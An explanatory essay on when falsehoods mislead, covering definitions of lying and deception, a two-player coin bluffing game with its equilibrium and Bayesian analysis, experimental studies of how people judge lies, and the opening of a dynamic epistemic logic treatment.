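# When a public falsehood misleads: lying, deception and false belief in communication among rational agents

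## Basic terms and a game in which lying is allowed

A false statement misleads when it leaves a hearer with a false belief, or at least further from the truth than before. Many falsehoods do not mislead. A hearer who expects a speaker to exaggerate can discount the claim, and one who can see the facts can ignore it. Philosophers have written about the difference between false and misleading statements since at least late antiquity, mostly in discussions of lying. Logicians, economists and biologists took it up much later. They defined deception to suit their own methods, and their definitions differ even on simple cases.

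At the end of March 2021, Volkswagen's American arm announced that it would rename its brand "Voltswagen" to stress its commitment to electric cars. The news release leaked on Monday, and a company spokesman insisted that it was genuine. On Tuesday the company mailed it to reporters. Several outlets, including the Associated Press, ran the name change as news (Krisher, 2021, *No, Volkswagen isn't changing its name after all*), and Volkswagen's share price rose by nearly 5% that day. The company then admitted that the announcement was an early April Fool's joke. A share price is a crude gauge of what people believe, since it moves for many reasons. The news stories are stronger evidence that people believed the announcement, because reporters do not usually print a name change that they think is a joke.

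In April 2003 Iraq's information minister, Mohammed Saeed al-Sahhaf, stood on the roof of the Palestine Hotel in Baghdad and told reporters that Iraq was winning the war. American armoured vehicles were manoeuvring in the grounds of the presidential palace, a mile away across the river. *The end of dust and smoke* (Hilsum, 2003) reports that most of his audience had spent the previous three hours on the hotel's balconies, watching and filming as Iraqi soldiers fled. He also told them, "There is no presence of American infidels in the city of Baghdad," according to *Iraqi Information Minister Continues Defiant Words*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL. The reporters at the hotel knew this was false, but the KSL story describes people across the region who hoped for an American defeat and embraced his version. The same sentence can mislead a distant audience and nobody present, so it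 makes little sense to ask whether a falsehood misleads without specifying the audience.

Volkswagen's statement misled the reporters who received it because they believed it, while al-Sahhaf's misled no reporters because they did not believe him. These cases are extremes, and most lies fall between them. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) uses fiction to illustrate both extremes. No reader believes the Grimm fairy tale in which a crab chases a hare and a cow has climbed onto a roof. In the film *The Invention of Lying*, the hero tells a bank clerk that he has 800 dollars in his account, and although her screen shows 300, she apologises for the error and pays him the 800. Most real hearers are somewhere in between. They know that the speaker has reasons to lie and sometimes does, they cannot check, and they give the statement only some weight. It is much less obvious whether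 a lie misleads a hearer like that.

### What the speaker believes

A falsehood is a statement that is false, whatever the speaker thinks. Whether the speaker is dishonest depends on the speaker's state of mind. Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three such states for any claim: the speaker believes it, believes its opposite, or has no belief either way. Since the claim may be true or false, there are six combinations.

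| The speaker | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| believes it | honest and right | honest mistake |
| believes its opposite | a lie that happens to be true | a lie of the ordinary kind |
| has no belief either way | a guess that comes off | a guess that fails |

The Volkswagen affair includes examples of two of the kinds in the boxes on the right. The company's spokesman lied when he said that a name change was coming, because he knew that it was not. The reporters who repeated the story in much the same words believed it, so they made an honest mistake. If a reporter had repeated it with no idea whether it was true, that would have been an example of the third kind.

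A lie can happen to be true. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, wants to mislead his interrogators, so he tells them that his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding in the cemetery. He believes that Gris is somewhere else, but Gris is in the cemetery, and the soldiers find him there. On the usual view, Pablo lied even though what he said about Gris was true. Augustine had already allowed for such cases in his treatise on lying of about 395. *On the Logic of Lying* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, 2012) quotes at length a passage in which Augustine judges the liar by "the sense of his own mind" and not by whether the words turn out true.

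Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, use only two rows, one for honest speakers and one for dishonest speakers, and divide each into true and false content. They call Pablo's statement an "erroneous lie" and an honest mistake an "erroneous truth". Two rows are enough because they count anyone who asserts what he does not believe as dishonest, which groups the guesser with the liar. Van Ditmarsch separates guessers from liars, partly because people commonly think it is worse to say what you believe to be false than to say what you merely do not believe to be true.

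He calls the third kind of statement "bluffing", which is unfortunate because a poker player who bluffs usually knows that her hand is weak. It is clearer to keep the word for card games, where a bluff is a false show of strength and the players know that the rules allow this. Most bluffs in this sense are lies in the three-way division above.

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Many philosophers would add that the speaker must also want the hearer to believe it, though others dispute this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls the version with this added condition the traditional definition. It does not require the hearer to believe the lie, so a schoolgirl who lies to her friend about having no homework has still lied if her friend does not believe her.

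### What the hearer comes to believe

Whether a speaker is lying does not determine what the hearer ends up believing. If al-Sahhaf had sincerely believed his own bulletins, they would have been honest mistakes, but the reporters, who had watched the palace fall, would have believed exactly what they believed anyway. An honest statement can also create a false belief. A newspaper that reports "Voltswagen" in good faith leaves its readers with the same false belief that Volkswagen's lie created. To mislead is to cause a hearer to hold a false belief, intentionally or not. To deceive is to mislead knowingly. Volkswagen therefore deceived people, while the newspaper misled its readers without deceiving them.

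"Belief" can mean two things here. In the everyday sense, and in most logic, belief is all or nothing: a hearer believes that the coin landed heads, believes that it did not, or has no view. In the second sense, belief is a matter of degree, called a credence, which is the probability that the hearer gives a statement, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who has seen a fair coin tossed but not seen it land has a credence of 1/2 in heads. If a half-trusted friend then reports heads, her credence might rise to 0.7, and she may still decline to say that she believes it. In that case her credence has changed a lot, but her all-or-nothing belief has not changed.

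Both of the opening statements were also public announcements, in the sense that all the hearers received the same statement and each knew that the others had received it. The standard logic of public announcements further assumes that every announcement is true and that every hearer accepts it without question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016). A plain fact, once announced, then becomes common knowledge: everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. These assumptions are a sensible simplification for logic puzzles, but they rule out the Volkswagen release, which was false, and al-Sahhaf's press conference, where the statements were false and the hearers did not accept them.

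### The rules of the coin game

Liar's Dice is a bluffing game in which players make claims about dice that their opponents cannot see. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues reduced it to two players and one coin. Their version is small enough to solve completely, and it still includes the difficult case of a hearer who knows that the speaker may be lying but cannot tell when.

Player *a* bets on heads and player *b* on tails, and each puts one euro into the pot. Player *a* tosses a coin and looks at it, keeping it hidden from *b*. Then she announces either "heads" or "tails". If she announces "tails", she surrenders, *b* takes the pot and the round ends. If she announces "heads", she adds a second euro, and *b* can either pass or challenge. If he passes, she takes the pot and he never sees the coin. If he challenges, he adds a second euro and uncovers the coin. Player *a* takes the pot if it shows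 heads, and *b* takes it if it shows tails. The rules let *a* announce either side whatever the coin shows, and both players know that.

| Coin | Announcement | Reply | *a* wins | *b* wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either | "tails" | none | −1 | +1 |
| either | "heads" | pass | +1 | −1 |
| heads | "heads" | challenge | +2 | −2 |
| tails | "heads" | challenge | −2 | +2 |

If the coin shows heads, *a* should announce "heads", because that wins her one or two euros and announcing "tails" would lose her one. She has a real choice only when the coin shows tails. She can then announce "tails" and lose one euro for certain, or bluff by announcing "heads" and hope that *b* passes.

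Suppose she is always honest. Then *b* should never challenge, because every "heads" is true and challenging it costs him a second euro. But if he never challenges, she should bluff every time. If she bluffs every time, "heads" carries no information and he should always challenge. And if he always challenges, bluffing loses her two euros and owning up loses only one, so she should go back to being honest. No pair of fixed habits is stable, because one player can always do better by switching.

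### The equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. Each player's expectations about the others are also correct. In this game, equilibrium requires each player to choose randomly between two actions, with probabilities that the opponent cannot exploit.

Call *a*'s lie rate *x*: the share of tails on which she announces "heads". If *b* always passes, she wins 1 euro on every heads, and on tails she wins 1 when she bluffs and loses 1 when she does not. Her average over both sides of the coin is

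½ · 1 + ½ · [*x* − (1 − *x*)] = *x*.

If *b* always challenges, she wins 2 on every heads, loses 2 on every bluff and loses 1 whenever she owns up, and her average is

½ · 2 + ½ · [−2*x* − (1 − *x*)] = (1 − *x*)/2.

Player *b* will pick whichever is smaller, so she does best by making the two equal. Setting *x* = (1 − *x*)/2 gives *x* = 1/3, which means she lies on one third of tails. She then averages 1/3 euro a round, and *b* cannot push that lower.

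Let *q* be the share of *a*'s "heads" announcements on which *b* passes. If the coin is tails, *a* loses 1 by admitting it. If she bluffs, she gets *q* · 1 + (1 − *q*) · (−2) = 3*q* − 2 on average. If that were more than −1, she would always bluff, and if it were less, she would never bluff. It equals −1 when *q* = 1/3, so *b* passes on a third of her "heads" announcements and challenges the rest.

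It helps to count the outcomes over 18 rounds in which everything happens to come out exactly in proportion.

| Coin and announcement | Rounds | *b* passes | *b* challenges | *a*'s total, in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, "heads" | 9 | 3 | 6 | +15 |
| tails, "heads" (a lie) | 3 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| tails, "tails" | 6 | – | – | −6 |
| all rounds | 18 | 4 | 8 | +6 |

Six euros over 18 rounds is again 1/3 euro per round. Player *a* lies in three of the 18 rounds, or 1/6, and *b* catches her in two, or 1/9 of all rounds. In the third, *b* passes and never finds out that she lied. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues say that *b* catches a lie in one sixth of all cases, but that is how often *a* lies.

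A second slip in their chapter matters more because it concerns the benefit of lying. They calculate that the honest strategy earns 1/6 euro against a *b* who passes one third of the time, and conclude that the honest player does worse. But by their own payoff table, *a* earns nothing from honest play if *b* passes and half a euro if he challenges, so her expected payoff is 1/3 · 0 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3 euro. She gets the same amount by lying at the equilibrium rate, so she would lose nothing by giving up lying as long as *b* keeps to his strategy.

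If she stopped lying, she would lose the advantage of *b*'s uncertainty. Once he notices that she has turned honest, he will pass every time, and her average will fall to 0. The count of 18 rounds shows where her profit comes from. Her three lies lose three euros in total, the same as if she had owned up, so in this game lying at best does as well as owning up. She makes her profit on the nine heads, especially the six that *b* challenges, and he challenges those true announcements only because some of her others are false.

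Player *a*'s advantage also depends on seeing the coin. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues consider a version in which she must announce without looking. She then has no belief about which side is up, so her announcements are guesses in the sense of the earlier table. Her best strategy is to announce "heads" every time, *b*'s is to challenge every time, and on average neither player wins anything.

### What *b* should think when he hears "heads"

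Before the announcement *b*'s credence in heads is 1/2. He hears "heads" from somebody who would announce it on every heads and on one tails in three. Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for revising a credence on new evidence: take the probability that the claim is true and the evidence turns up, and divide it by the probability that the evidence turns up at all. The coin lands heads, with *a* announcing it, half the time. It lands tails, with *a* announcing "heads" anyway, 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/6 of the time. So

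credence in heads after "heads" = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = (1/2) / (2/3) = 3/4.

The 18 rounds give the same answer. Player *a* announces "heads" in 12 of them, and in 9 of the 12 the coin does show heads. (If she announces "tails", his credence in heads drops to 0, since she would never surrender with a winning coin.)

At a credence of 3/4, which only a lie rate of one third produces, he has no reason to prefer either reply. Passing loses him 1 euro. Challenging loses him 2 euros with probability 3/4 and wins him 2 with probability 1/4, which averages 3/4 · (−2) + 1/4 · 2 = −1. He should pass if his credence is above 3/4 and challenge if it is below.

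Hearers who respond to the announcement less carefully do worse once *a* notices. If *b* is credulous and takes every "heads" as true, he always passes, so she can announce "heads" on every toss and win a euro each round. If he ignores her announcements, his probability for heads stays at 1/2 and he always challenges. She can then play honestly, folding on tails and collecting two euros on heads, so he loses an average of half a euro a round, compared with a third of a euro in equilibrium.

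A classroom experiment gives some evidence on whether real people reach 3/4. Economists know the same game as "stripped-down poker", from *Stripped-Down Poker* by Reiley, Urbancic and Walker (2008), who designed it for teaching. An ace replaces heads, a king replaces tails, and a raise replaces the announcement. Turocy's *Covering Your Posterior* derives the same solution (bluff on a third of kings, call two thirds of raises, and have credence 3/4 that a raise means an ace) and reports how four classes of students played the game, with new anonymous opponents each round. Two classes were shown only how many players had raised with each card. Those students bluffed too much, so a raise meant an ace less than three quarters of the time, and their opponents should have called every raise. Instead, they called less often than the equilibrium rate of two thirds. Turocy suggests that this may have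 been because some of them had lost two dollars to a real ace. The other two classes were also shown how often a raise had meant an ace, and in those classes the figure stayed close to 3/4. Four classes is not much evidence, but it suggests that people can use the right credence when they are given it and have trouble working it out from raw counts.

Suppose that *b* knows the odds. The coin lands tails, and *a*, who knows this, announces "heads". *b*'s credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 3/4. He never comes to believe outright that the coin shows heads, however, and 3/4 is the correct credence given what he has heard. The logicians who devised the game hold that nobody in it is misled, but anyone who judges by credences can object that in three rounds out of 18 *b* ends up further from the truth than he began.

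## Lying as an attempt to deceive, and lies that fool nobody

Whether player *b* is misled in the coin game depends on what he ends up believing. Philosophers have mostly started with the speaker instead, asking what she must be trying to do for her statement to count as a lie. The traditional answer is that she must be trying to make somebody believe it. If so, a speaker who knows that she cannot fool anyone cannot lie, which is hard to reconcile with how often people call brazen denials lies.

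### The traditional definition

The traditional definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, has four conditions.

To lie, a speaker has to make a statement, using words or other signs with an agreed meaning. A nod can count, and so can silence if everyone understands it as an answer. In *People v. Meza* (1987), a Californian case, a prospective juror committed perjury by failing to raise his hand. A wig or a fake smile can deceive people, but it is not a lie because it is not a statement.

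To lie, a speaker also has to believe that her statement is false. In a joke that was reputedly Freud's favourite, Pavel tells a fellow traveller, Trofim, that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim replies that Pavel is a liar, because he said Pinsk to make Trofim think he was going to Minsk, when he really is going to Pinsk. Pavel may well have been trying to deceive Trofim, but he knew his statement was true, so he did not lie.

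On this definition, a liar must be trying to deceive the person she is talking to. Suppose two criminals know the FBI is tapping their phone, and one tells the other a false time for a pick-up. They are trying to deceive the agents, but they are not lying to them in this sense.

Finally, the speaker must intend the hearer to believe the statement itself. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" is not lying if he expects the visitor to understand only that this is a bad time to call.

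The last condition is the best part of the definition. It explains why actors, novelists and sarcastic friends are not lying when they say things they believe to be false, since they do not want anyone to take their words as true. The condition also fits the usual reason for lying, which is that the liar gains something if the hearer believes her.

The debate goes back at least to Augustine. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists him among those who think that saying what you believe to be false is enough for lying, while Viebahn, in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, finds it unclear which side he was on. Augustine discusses a benevolent adviser who says something he believes to be false to a distrustful traveller. The adviser is not trying to deceive the traveller, because he expects him to disbelieve the statement and end up with the truth.

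Later defenders repaired the definition in two ways. One repair deals with a crime boss who secretly suspects a henchman of informing but tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss does not expect the henchman to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss believes it. James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, therefore says that the liar may want the hearer either to believe the statement or to believe that the speaker believes it.

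Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan (1977) defined lying in terms of trust. For them, a liar asserts something she does not believe, and a statement is an assertion only if the speaker thinks the circumstances entitle the hearer to take her as sincere. Lying is therefore a breach of faith, which other kinds of deception need not be. On this definition, if a robber has you by the throat and you falsely tell him that you have no money, you have not lied, because you do not think he is entitled to expect the truth. Many people find this result odd. Thomas Carson objects that, by the same reasoning, a notorious liar could never lie to people he knows distrust him.

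### The student and the dean

A bald-faced lie is a lie told when speaker and hearers all know that it is false. In Carson's best-known example (2006), a student is caught cheating in an exam. The dean has conclusive evidence but is afraid of lawsuits and punishes only students who confess, and the student knows this. When the dean asks about it, the student says, "I did not cheat." The student knows that the dean knows this is false, and goes unpunished.

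Most people would say that the student lied, but he seems to have no intention to deceive. He does not need the dean to believe him, since the policy protects anyone who does not confess. Carson adds that a hard-boiled student might even enjoy the thought that the dean knows. The student also could not sensibly intend to convince the dean, because people cannot rationally intend what they believe is impossible.

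Roy Sorensen (2007) gave more examples. In one, a journalist at an Iraqi hospital during the war could see patients in uniform and asked a doctor about them. The doctor replied, "I see no uniforms." Al-Sahhaf's statements on the hotel roof are similar but less clear, because he may have been trying to deceive his distant audience.

Such cases have changed how theorists define lying. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying*, most now accept that some lies involve no intention to deceive. But their definitions then need another condition to replace that intention, because otherwise actors and satirists would count as liars.

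### What could replace the intention

Carson replaces the intent to deceive with a guarantee of truth. He holds that you lie if you make a false statement you do not believe, in a setting where you thereby warrant its truth, meaning that you promise, explicitly or implicitly, that it is true. You must also not believe that you are making no such promise. Carson is willing to drop the requirement that the statement be false. An actor on stage makes no such promise, but the student does, because a dean's questions call for truthful answers.

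Carson's example of two hardened negotiators creates a problem. Each misstates their highest price, expects the other to do the same, and does not mind. Carson concludes that they do not warrant these statements and so are not lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the student seems to be in the same position, since the dean does not expect the truth from him either. Sorensen similarly argues that you cannot guarantee something that everyone present knows to be false.

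Carson could plausibly answer that the negotiators share a practice in which statements about price need not be true, while the dean and the student do not. The dean and the student both know that this one statement is false, but the rule that students must answer truthfully still applies, which is why the dean could reasonably be angry. This answer fits less well with Carson's remark that warranting a statement presupposes using it to "invite or influence belief", which he would probably have to give up.

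In Jennifer Saul's version, a speaker lies if she says what she believes to be false and believes, rightly or wrongly, that she is in a setting where statements carry a warrant. Saul admits that some cases remain unclear, such as whether citizens are lying when a totalitarian state forces them to recite praise that neither they nor their hearers believe.

Don Fallis (2009) defines lying as breaking the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational rule against saying what you believe to be false, while believing that the rule is in force. This definition wrongly counts Mark Antony as a liar when he tells the crowd over Caesar's body that Brutus is an honourable man. The rule is in force and Antony does not believe what he says, but he is being ironic and the crowd understands him. Fallis later added the requirement that a liar intend to communicate something false. This excludes Antony, who intends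 to communicate the opposite of what he says.

Andreas Stokke uses the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's idea of common ground, which is what everyone in a conversation accepts for the purposes of the conversation, believes that everyone accepts, and so on. People can accept something in this sense without believing it. For Stokke, you lie if you say something you believe to be false and thereby propose to add it to the common ground. The student proposes that he and the dean proceed as if he had not cheated, and they more or less do.

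Critics doubt that adding something to the common ground is enough for an assertion. In one of Stalnaker's examples, two party guests refer to someone as "the man drinking a martini" because it is a convenient way to pick him out, although both know that his drink is not a martini. If a shared pretence like this can add something to the common ground, then doing so looks too weak to be assertion. If Stokke requires more than pretence, it is unclear that the student wants it from the dean, because he needs the dean to close the case and does not much care what the dean accepts.

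The economist Joel Sobel avoids the problem by not requiring an intent to deceive. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), he defines a message as a lie if its accepted meaning is false given what the speaker believes. This definition has the drawback of usually counting ironic statements as lies, but it lets him tell whether a player has lied without knowing what she hoped to achieve.

These differences matter for the coin game. Suppose the coin shows tails and player *a* announces "heads". The table's verdicts on her bluff are inferred from each definition.

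| Account | What a lie needs besides a statement the speaker does not believe | The student | The bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | an intention that the hearer believe it | no lie | a lie only if *a* means *b* to believe her |
| Chisholm and Feehan | the speaker thinks the hearer is entitled to take her as sincere | no lie | probably no lie |
| Carson | a guarantee of truth | lie | no lie |
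| Fallis (2009) | the speaker thinks the rule against saying what you believe false is in force | lie | no lie |
| Stokke | a proposal to add it to the common ground | lie | doubtful |
| Sobel | nothing | lie | lie |

Player *a* resembles the negotiators more than the student. The rules let her announce either side, and *b* knows this, so she neither guarantees that her announcement is true nor breaks a rule of conversation. Stokke's test gives no clear result, because *b* can pass without accepting, even for the sake of the game, that the coin shows heads. Many philosophers would therefore deny that she lies, while Sobel and the logicians who devised the game call what she does lying. The two groups use the word differently but can agree on everything that happens in the game.

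### Replies on behalf of the traditional view

Defenders of the traditional definition can deny that the student asserts anything. Ishani Maitra argues that he only acts as if he were asserting something, somewhat like an actor. Viebahn answers that people can respond to the student's denial as they would to an assertion. The dean could ask, "Are you sure you didn't cheat?", but it would make no sense to ask an actor playing Hamlet whether he is sure about the ghost. This is a good reason to count the denial as an assertion, though it settles little about more ritualized cases, such as recitations in a totalitarian state.

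Another reply is that bald-faced liars do want to deceive somebody. Perhaps the student is trying to deceive the university, which the dean represents, or whoever reads the file later. Real cases may often be like this, including al-Sahhaf's. But philosophers can stipulate that the liar in their example has no other audience he wants to deceive. In a companion case, a witness to a crime gives false testimony because the defendant's associates will kill him otherwise. He would rather the jury, the judge and even newspaper readers did not believe him. Some critics say that testimony given under such a threat is not genuine assertion, which returns to Maitra's reply.

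Jennifer Lackey (2013) keeps the link between lying and deception by broadening what counts as deception. On her definition, a liar must intend to be deceptive, either by creating a false belief or by concealing information. She argues that the student conceals something because he withholds the admission the dean needs to punish him.

This keeps the wording of the traditional view, but only by using "deception" very broadly. The student would withhold the same admission if he said "I would rather not answer", and few people would call that deceptive. The dean also gains no false belief and loses no knowledge, so what Lackey calls deception here need not mislead anyone.

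Some cases also seem to fall outside her definition altogether. In one from Krstić (2021), a murderer named Tony is hiding in Pinocchio's house when the police knock and ask whether he is there. Pinocchio wants to give him away but is afraid of what Tony will do. He knows that his nose grows whenever he intends to lie, and that the police know this but Tony does not. So he tells the police that Tony is not in the house, which he believes is false, so that his nose will grow and they will learn the truth. Krstić concludes that this is a genuine lie, even though Pinocchio does not intend to deceive the police.

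Pinocchio does want to deceive Tony, who would be dangerous if he understood what was going on. A definition that let the liar's target be anyone within earshot would therefore count this case as a lie. The philosopher Glen Newey has proposed such a definition, but it drops the traditional requirement that the liar address the person she wants to deceive.

### What ordinary speakers call a lie

Both sides claim to be describing the ordinary meaning of "lie", so researchers have asked ordinary speakers. Linda Coleman and Paul Kay were the first, in 1981. They wrote eight stories, one for each combination of three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it to be false, and the speaker intends to deceive. Readers rated how far the character in each story had lied. *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), a post on hellog, a Japanese blog about the history of English, quotes their conclusions.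 In all nineteen pairs where one story had every element of the other and at least one more, most readers gave the fuller story the higher score. The speaker's belief mattered most, the intention to deceive came second, and actual falsity mattered least.

Coleman and Kay inferred that "lie" has no strict definition but has a prototype, which statements can match more or less closely. On a scale from 1 to 7, the story with all three elements averaged 6.96, and a false statement made without intent to deceive averaged 4.70. If they are right, whether a lie *must* involve an intention to deceive has no sharp answer, although lies told with that intention are better examples of lying.

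Those scores come from *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* (Arico and Fallis, 2013). Arico and Fallis then tested bald-faced lies directly by giving 216 undergraduates short stories in several versions. In one, Susan knows that Peter skipped a promised chore to go to a baseball game. Her aunt, holding Peter's ticket stub, asks whether he stayed at home, and Susan says he did. Bald-faced lies like this averaged 6.88 out of 7, compared with 6.89 for ordinary lies, and nearly 94% of the students gave them the maximum score.

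The same students gave an average rating of 6.34 to false statements that came with a disclaimer, such as a jogger's "I wouldn't tell you if I did; but, no". This result is hard for Carson to explain, since a speaker who adds such a disclaimer seems to withdraw her guarantee. Arico and Fallis concluded that Fallis's definition fitted the answers best. A sceptic could reply that the disclaimers weakened the guarantee without removing it.

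A bigger gap in the study is that Arico and Fallis did not ask the students whether the speakers intended to deceive. They thought it highly unlikely that 98% of the students had seen an attempt at deception in a story where the hearer was holding the evidence. Later researchers did ask, and their results cast doubt on this assumption. Jörg Meibauer (2016) found that people judged bald-faced lies to be lies and also thought the speakers intended to deceive. Rutschmann and Wiegmann (2017), in *No need for an intention to deceive?*, found the same. If people think that Susan is trying to deceive her aunt, the fact that they call her a liar is not evidence against the traditional definition.

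Rutschmann and Wiegmann found better evidence in what they call indifferent lies, where the speaker does not care whether anyone believes her. Participants judged these to be lies and saw no intention to deceive. In *Bald-Faced Lies, Blushing, and Noses that Grow* (2022), Krstić and Wiegmann then tested cases in which a visible sign such as a blush gives the liar away. According to Viebahn, clear majorities said that Pinocchio lied to the police and that he did not intend to deceive them.

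Overall, the experiments favour the view that ordinary speakers do not consider an intention to deceive necessary for lying. But the support comes mainly from the cases of indifferent liars and growing noses, and much less from the case of the student and the dean, which started the argument. It is also unclear what participants mean when they say that Susan intends to deceive. Some may think she hopes to get away with it, while others may be using "deceive" loosely for any dishonest evasion.

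Small changes in wording can have large effects in this kind of study. When Turri and Turri (2015) described a speaker who tried to lie but accidentally told the truth, more than 80% of participants said he had lied. When the options were "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied", 90% chose the second. Wiegmann and colleagues (2016) suspected that people chose the second answer to indicate that the statement was true. When they added that fact to both options, a clear majority said he had lied.

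### Deceiving with a true statement

A speaker can also deceive without saying anything false. Wiegmann's *Is lying morally different from misleading?* gives an example. Dennis is going to Paul's party tonight after a long day at work. Rebecca, whom he finds annoying, asks whether he is going, and he suspects she will come only if he does. He could say, "No, I'm not going to Paul's party", which would be a lie. Instead he says, "I have to work", and Rebecca concludes that he is not going.

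Dennis does have to work, so what he says is true, but what he implies is false. Rebecca asked a yes-or-no question and assumes that his reply is meant to answer it. His reply answers it only if work will keep him away from the party, so she infers that it will. Grice called this a conversational implicature, an implication that the hearer works out by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. Philosophers often reserve "misleading" for implying something false by saying something true, to contrast it with lying, although a successful lie misleads people too.

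One way to tell the two apart is to accuse the speaker of lying and see how he can defend himself. Dennis can say, "I never claimed I wasn't going. I said I had to work, and I did." This defence is shabby but consistent, and he could not use it if he had said that he was not going.

The line between lying and misleading is less sharp in practice. A gardener with a miserable crop who says that she has "tomatoes coming out of my ears" has implied her falsehood, since nobody takes the words literally, but she could hardly defend herself by appealing to their literal meaning. Viebahn therefore argues that lying differs from misleading in that the speaker commits herself to the false claim, whatever words she uses. Reins and Wiegmann found some support for this in *Is Lying Bound to Commitment?* (2021), a study of 300 people. Participants accepted that speakers can lie indirectly, and their judgements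 closely followed how far they thought the speaker had committed herself.

Weissman and Terkourafi (2019) tested fifteen stories with false implicatures, and participants rated only two of them as lies. Wiegmann later reran the stories with an added sentence stating that the speaker wanted the hearer to believe the false implication. The ratings rose for all fifteen, and nine were now clearly on the "lie" side of the scale. So people may not require an intention to deceive, but it makes them more likely to call something a lie, much as one would expect from Coleman and Kay's prototype.

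Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that deliberately misleading someone is no better than lying to them if everything else is held fixed, and that except in very special contexts a person who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. This contradicts the common view that Dennis does something less bad by saying "I have to work" than he would by lying outright. Either way, he wants Rebecca to have the same false belief, and she makes the same decision because of it. If the act is wrong because of what he is trying to do to her and what then happens, his choice of words makes no moral difference.

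Saul's opponents need to identify a wrong that depends on the words a speaker uses. In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler argues that this wrong is unfairness. Speakers of a language benefit from a convention of truthfulness, and a liar takes the benefit while breaking the convention, whereas Dennis keeps to it. This account also explains why bald-faced lies are wrong, which is hard to explain if lying is wrong only because it deceives. *Better Lie* argues instead that misleading is generally worse than lying. A liar relies on the hearer to accept what he asserts, but Dennis also relies on Rebecca to work out what he must mean, so he exploits more of her trust.

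Ordinary people's judgements partly support Saul's view. Wiegmann reports a study in which 761 participants compared ten matched pairs of lies and misleading truths. They generally judged the two morally equal and equally damaging to future trust. But when asked which they would choose if they had to deceive someone, a clear majority preferred the misleading truth. They may think it is easier to defend afterwards, or they may feel better about it.

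### What the hearer ends up believing

Dennis deceives Rebecca without lying, and the student lies to the dean without deceiving him, so a definition of lying cannot settle whether a hearer has been misled. That takes a definition of deception, which philosophers also disagree about. On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Chisholm and Feehan also count cases in which the hearer loses a true belief or fails to gain one, which they call negative deception. Mahon thinks that this only keeps people in the dark and does not deceive them, since someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is has not made the same mistake as someone who thinks it is Riga.

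None of player *a*'s three lies in 18 rounds of the coin game deceives *b* on the traditional definition, because *b* never believes any of them outright. Chisholm and Feehan could count as deception the one lie that *b* does not challenge, since an honest "tails" would have told him what the coin showed. But all three lies raise *b*'s credence in heads, and neither definition covers that change, because both apply only to beliefs that a hearer has or lacks. Sobel works with credences and asks whether another message would have left *b* closer to the truth.

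## The logical account: a falsehood misleads when it is taken for the truth

Logicians want to know exactly what a hearer believes after a statement, given what she believed before it, and they mostly leave the speaker's motives aside. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues agree with Augustine that a liar intends to be believed, but they calculate only whether the hearer ends up with a false belief.

### Statements that change a model

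A possible-worlds model is a list of situations, which logicians call worlds, with arrows between them for each agent. An agent's arrows run from each world to the worlds she would consider possible if she were in it. She believes whatever is true in every world her arrows lead to.

Just after player *a* has looked at the coin in the coin game, there are two worlds, heads and tails. Player *a*'s arrow from each world leads only back to that world, because she knows which one she is in. Player *b*'s arrows lead from each world to both. So if the coin shows tails, *a* believes that it shows tails, and *b* has no belief about which side is up. But he believes that *a* knows, because she knows in both worlds he considers possible.

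Dynamic epistemic logic treats a statement as an operation that turns one model into another. What *b* believes after the statement is what he believes in the new model. In the standard logic of public announcements, the operation deletes every world in which the statement is false. If somebody truthfully announces that the coin shows tails, the operation deletes the heads world, and *b*'s only remaining arrow leads to the tails world.

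A false announcement would delete the actual world, leaving no way to determine what anyone believes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the logic then counts every claim about what holds after the announcement as true, which makes it useless for studying lies.

### A lie told to two hearers

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues start with a simple lie. Agent *a* knows that *p* is true but tells *b* and *c*, who do not know whether *p* is true, that it is false. Suppose *a* is a witness in court, *p* is the claim that the accused was out on the evening of 6 June, and she testifies that he was at home.

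A court usually questions an alibi witness on the understanding that she knows the answer, even if nobody can check it, so a model with two worlds is enough. In world 0, the actual one, *p* is true, and in world 1 it is false. Agent *a*'s arrows lead from each world only to itself, while *b*'s and *c*'s lead from each world to both. If the hearers might also wonder whether *a* knows where the accused was, the model needs four worlds, because *p* may be true or false and *a* may or may not know which.

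The statement needs a model too, because the agents may have different ideas about what kind of statement it is. An event model lists the events that might be taking place, each with a condition that must hold for it to happen. Its arrows show which events each agent considers possible. The worlds of the combined model are pairs, each made up of a world from the original model and an event whose condition holds there. An agent has an arrow from one pair to another if she has one from the first world to the second and one from the first event to the second.

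Suppose one treats *a*'s testimony as an ordinary truthful announcement that *p* is false. The event that actually takes place then has the condition that *p* is false. But *p* is true in the actual world, so this world and this event cannot form a pair. The new model therefore has no actual world, even though the testimony was given.

The solution is an event model with two events, in which the hearers are wrong about which one is taking place.

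| Event | Condition | *a* thinks it is | *b* and *c* think it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lie (actual) | *a* believes *p* | the lie | an honest statement |
| an honest statement | *p* is false | an honest statement | an honest statement |

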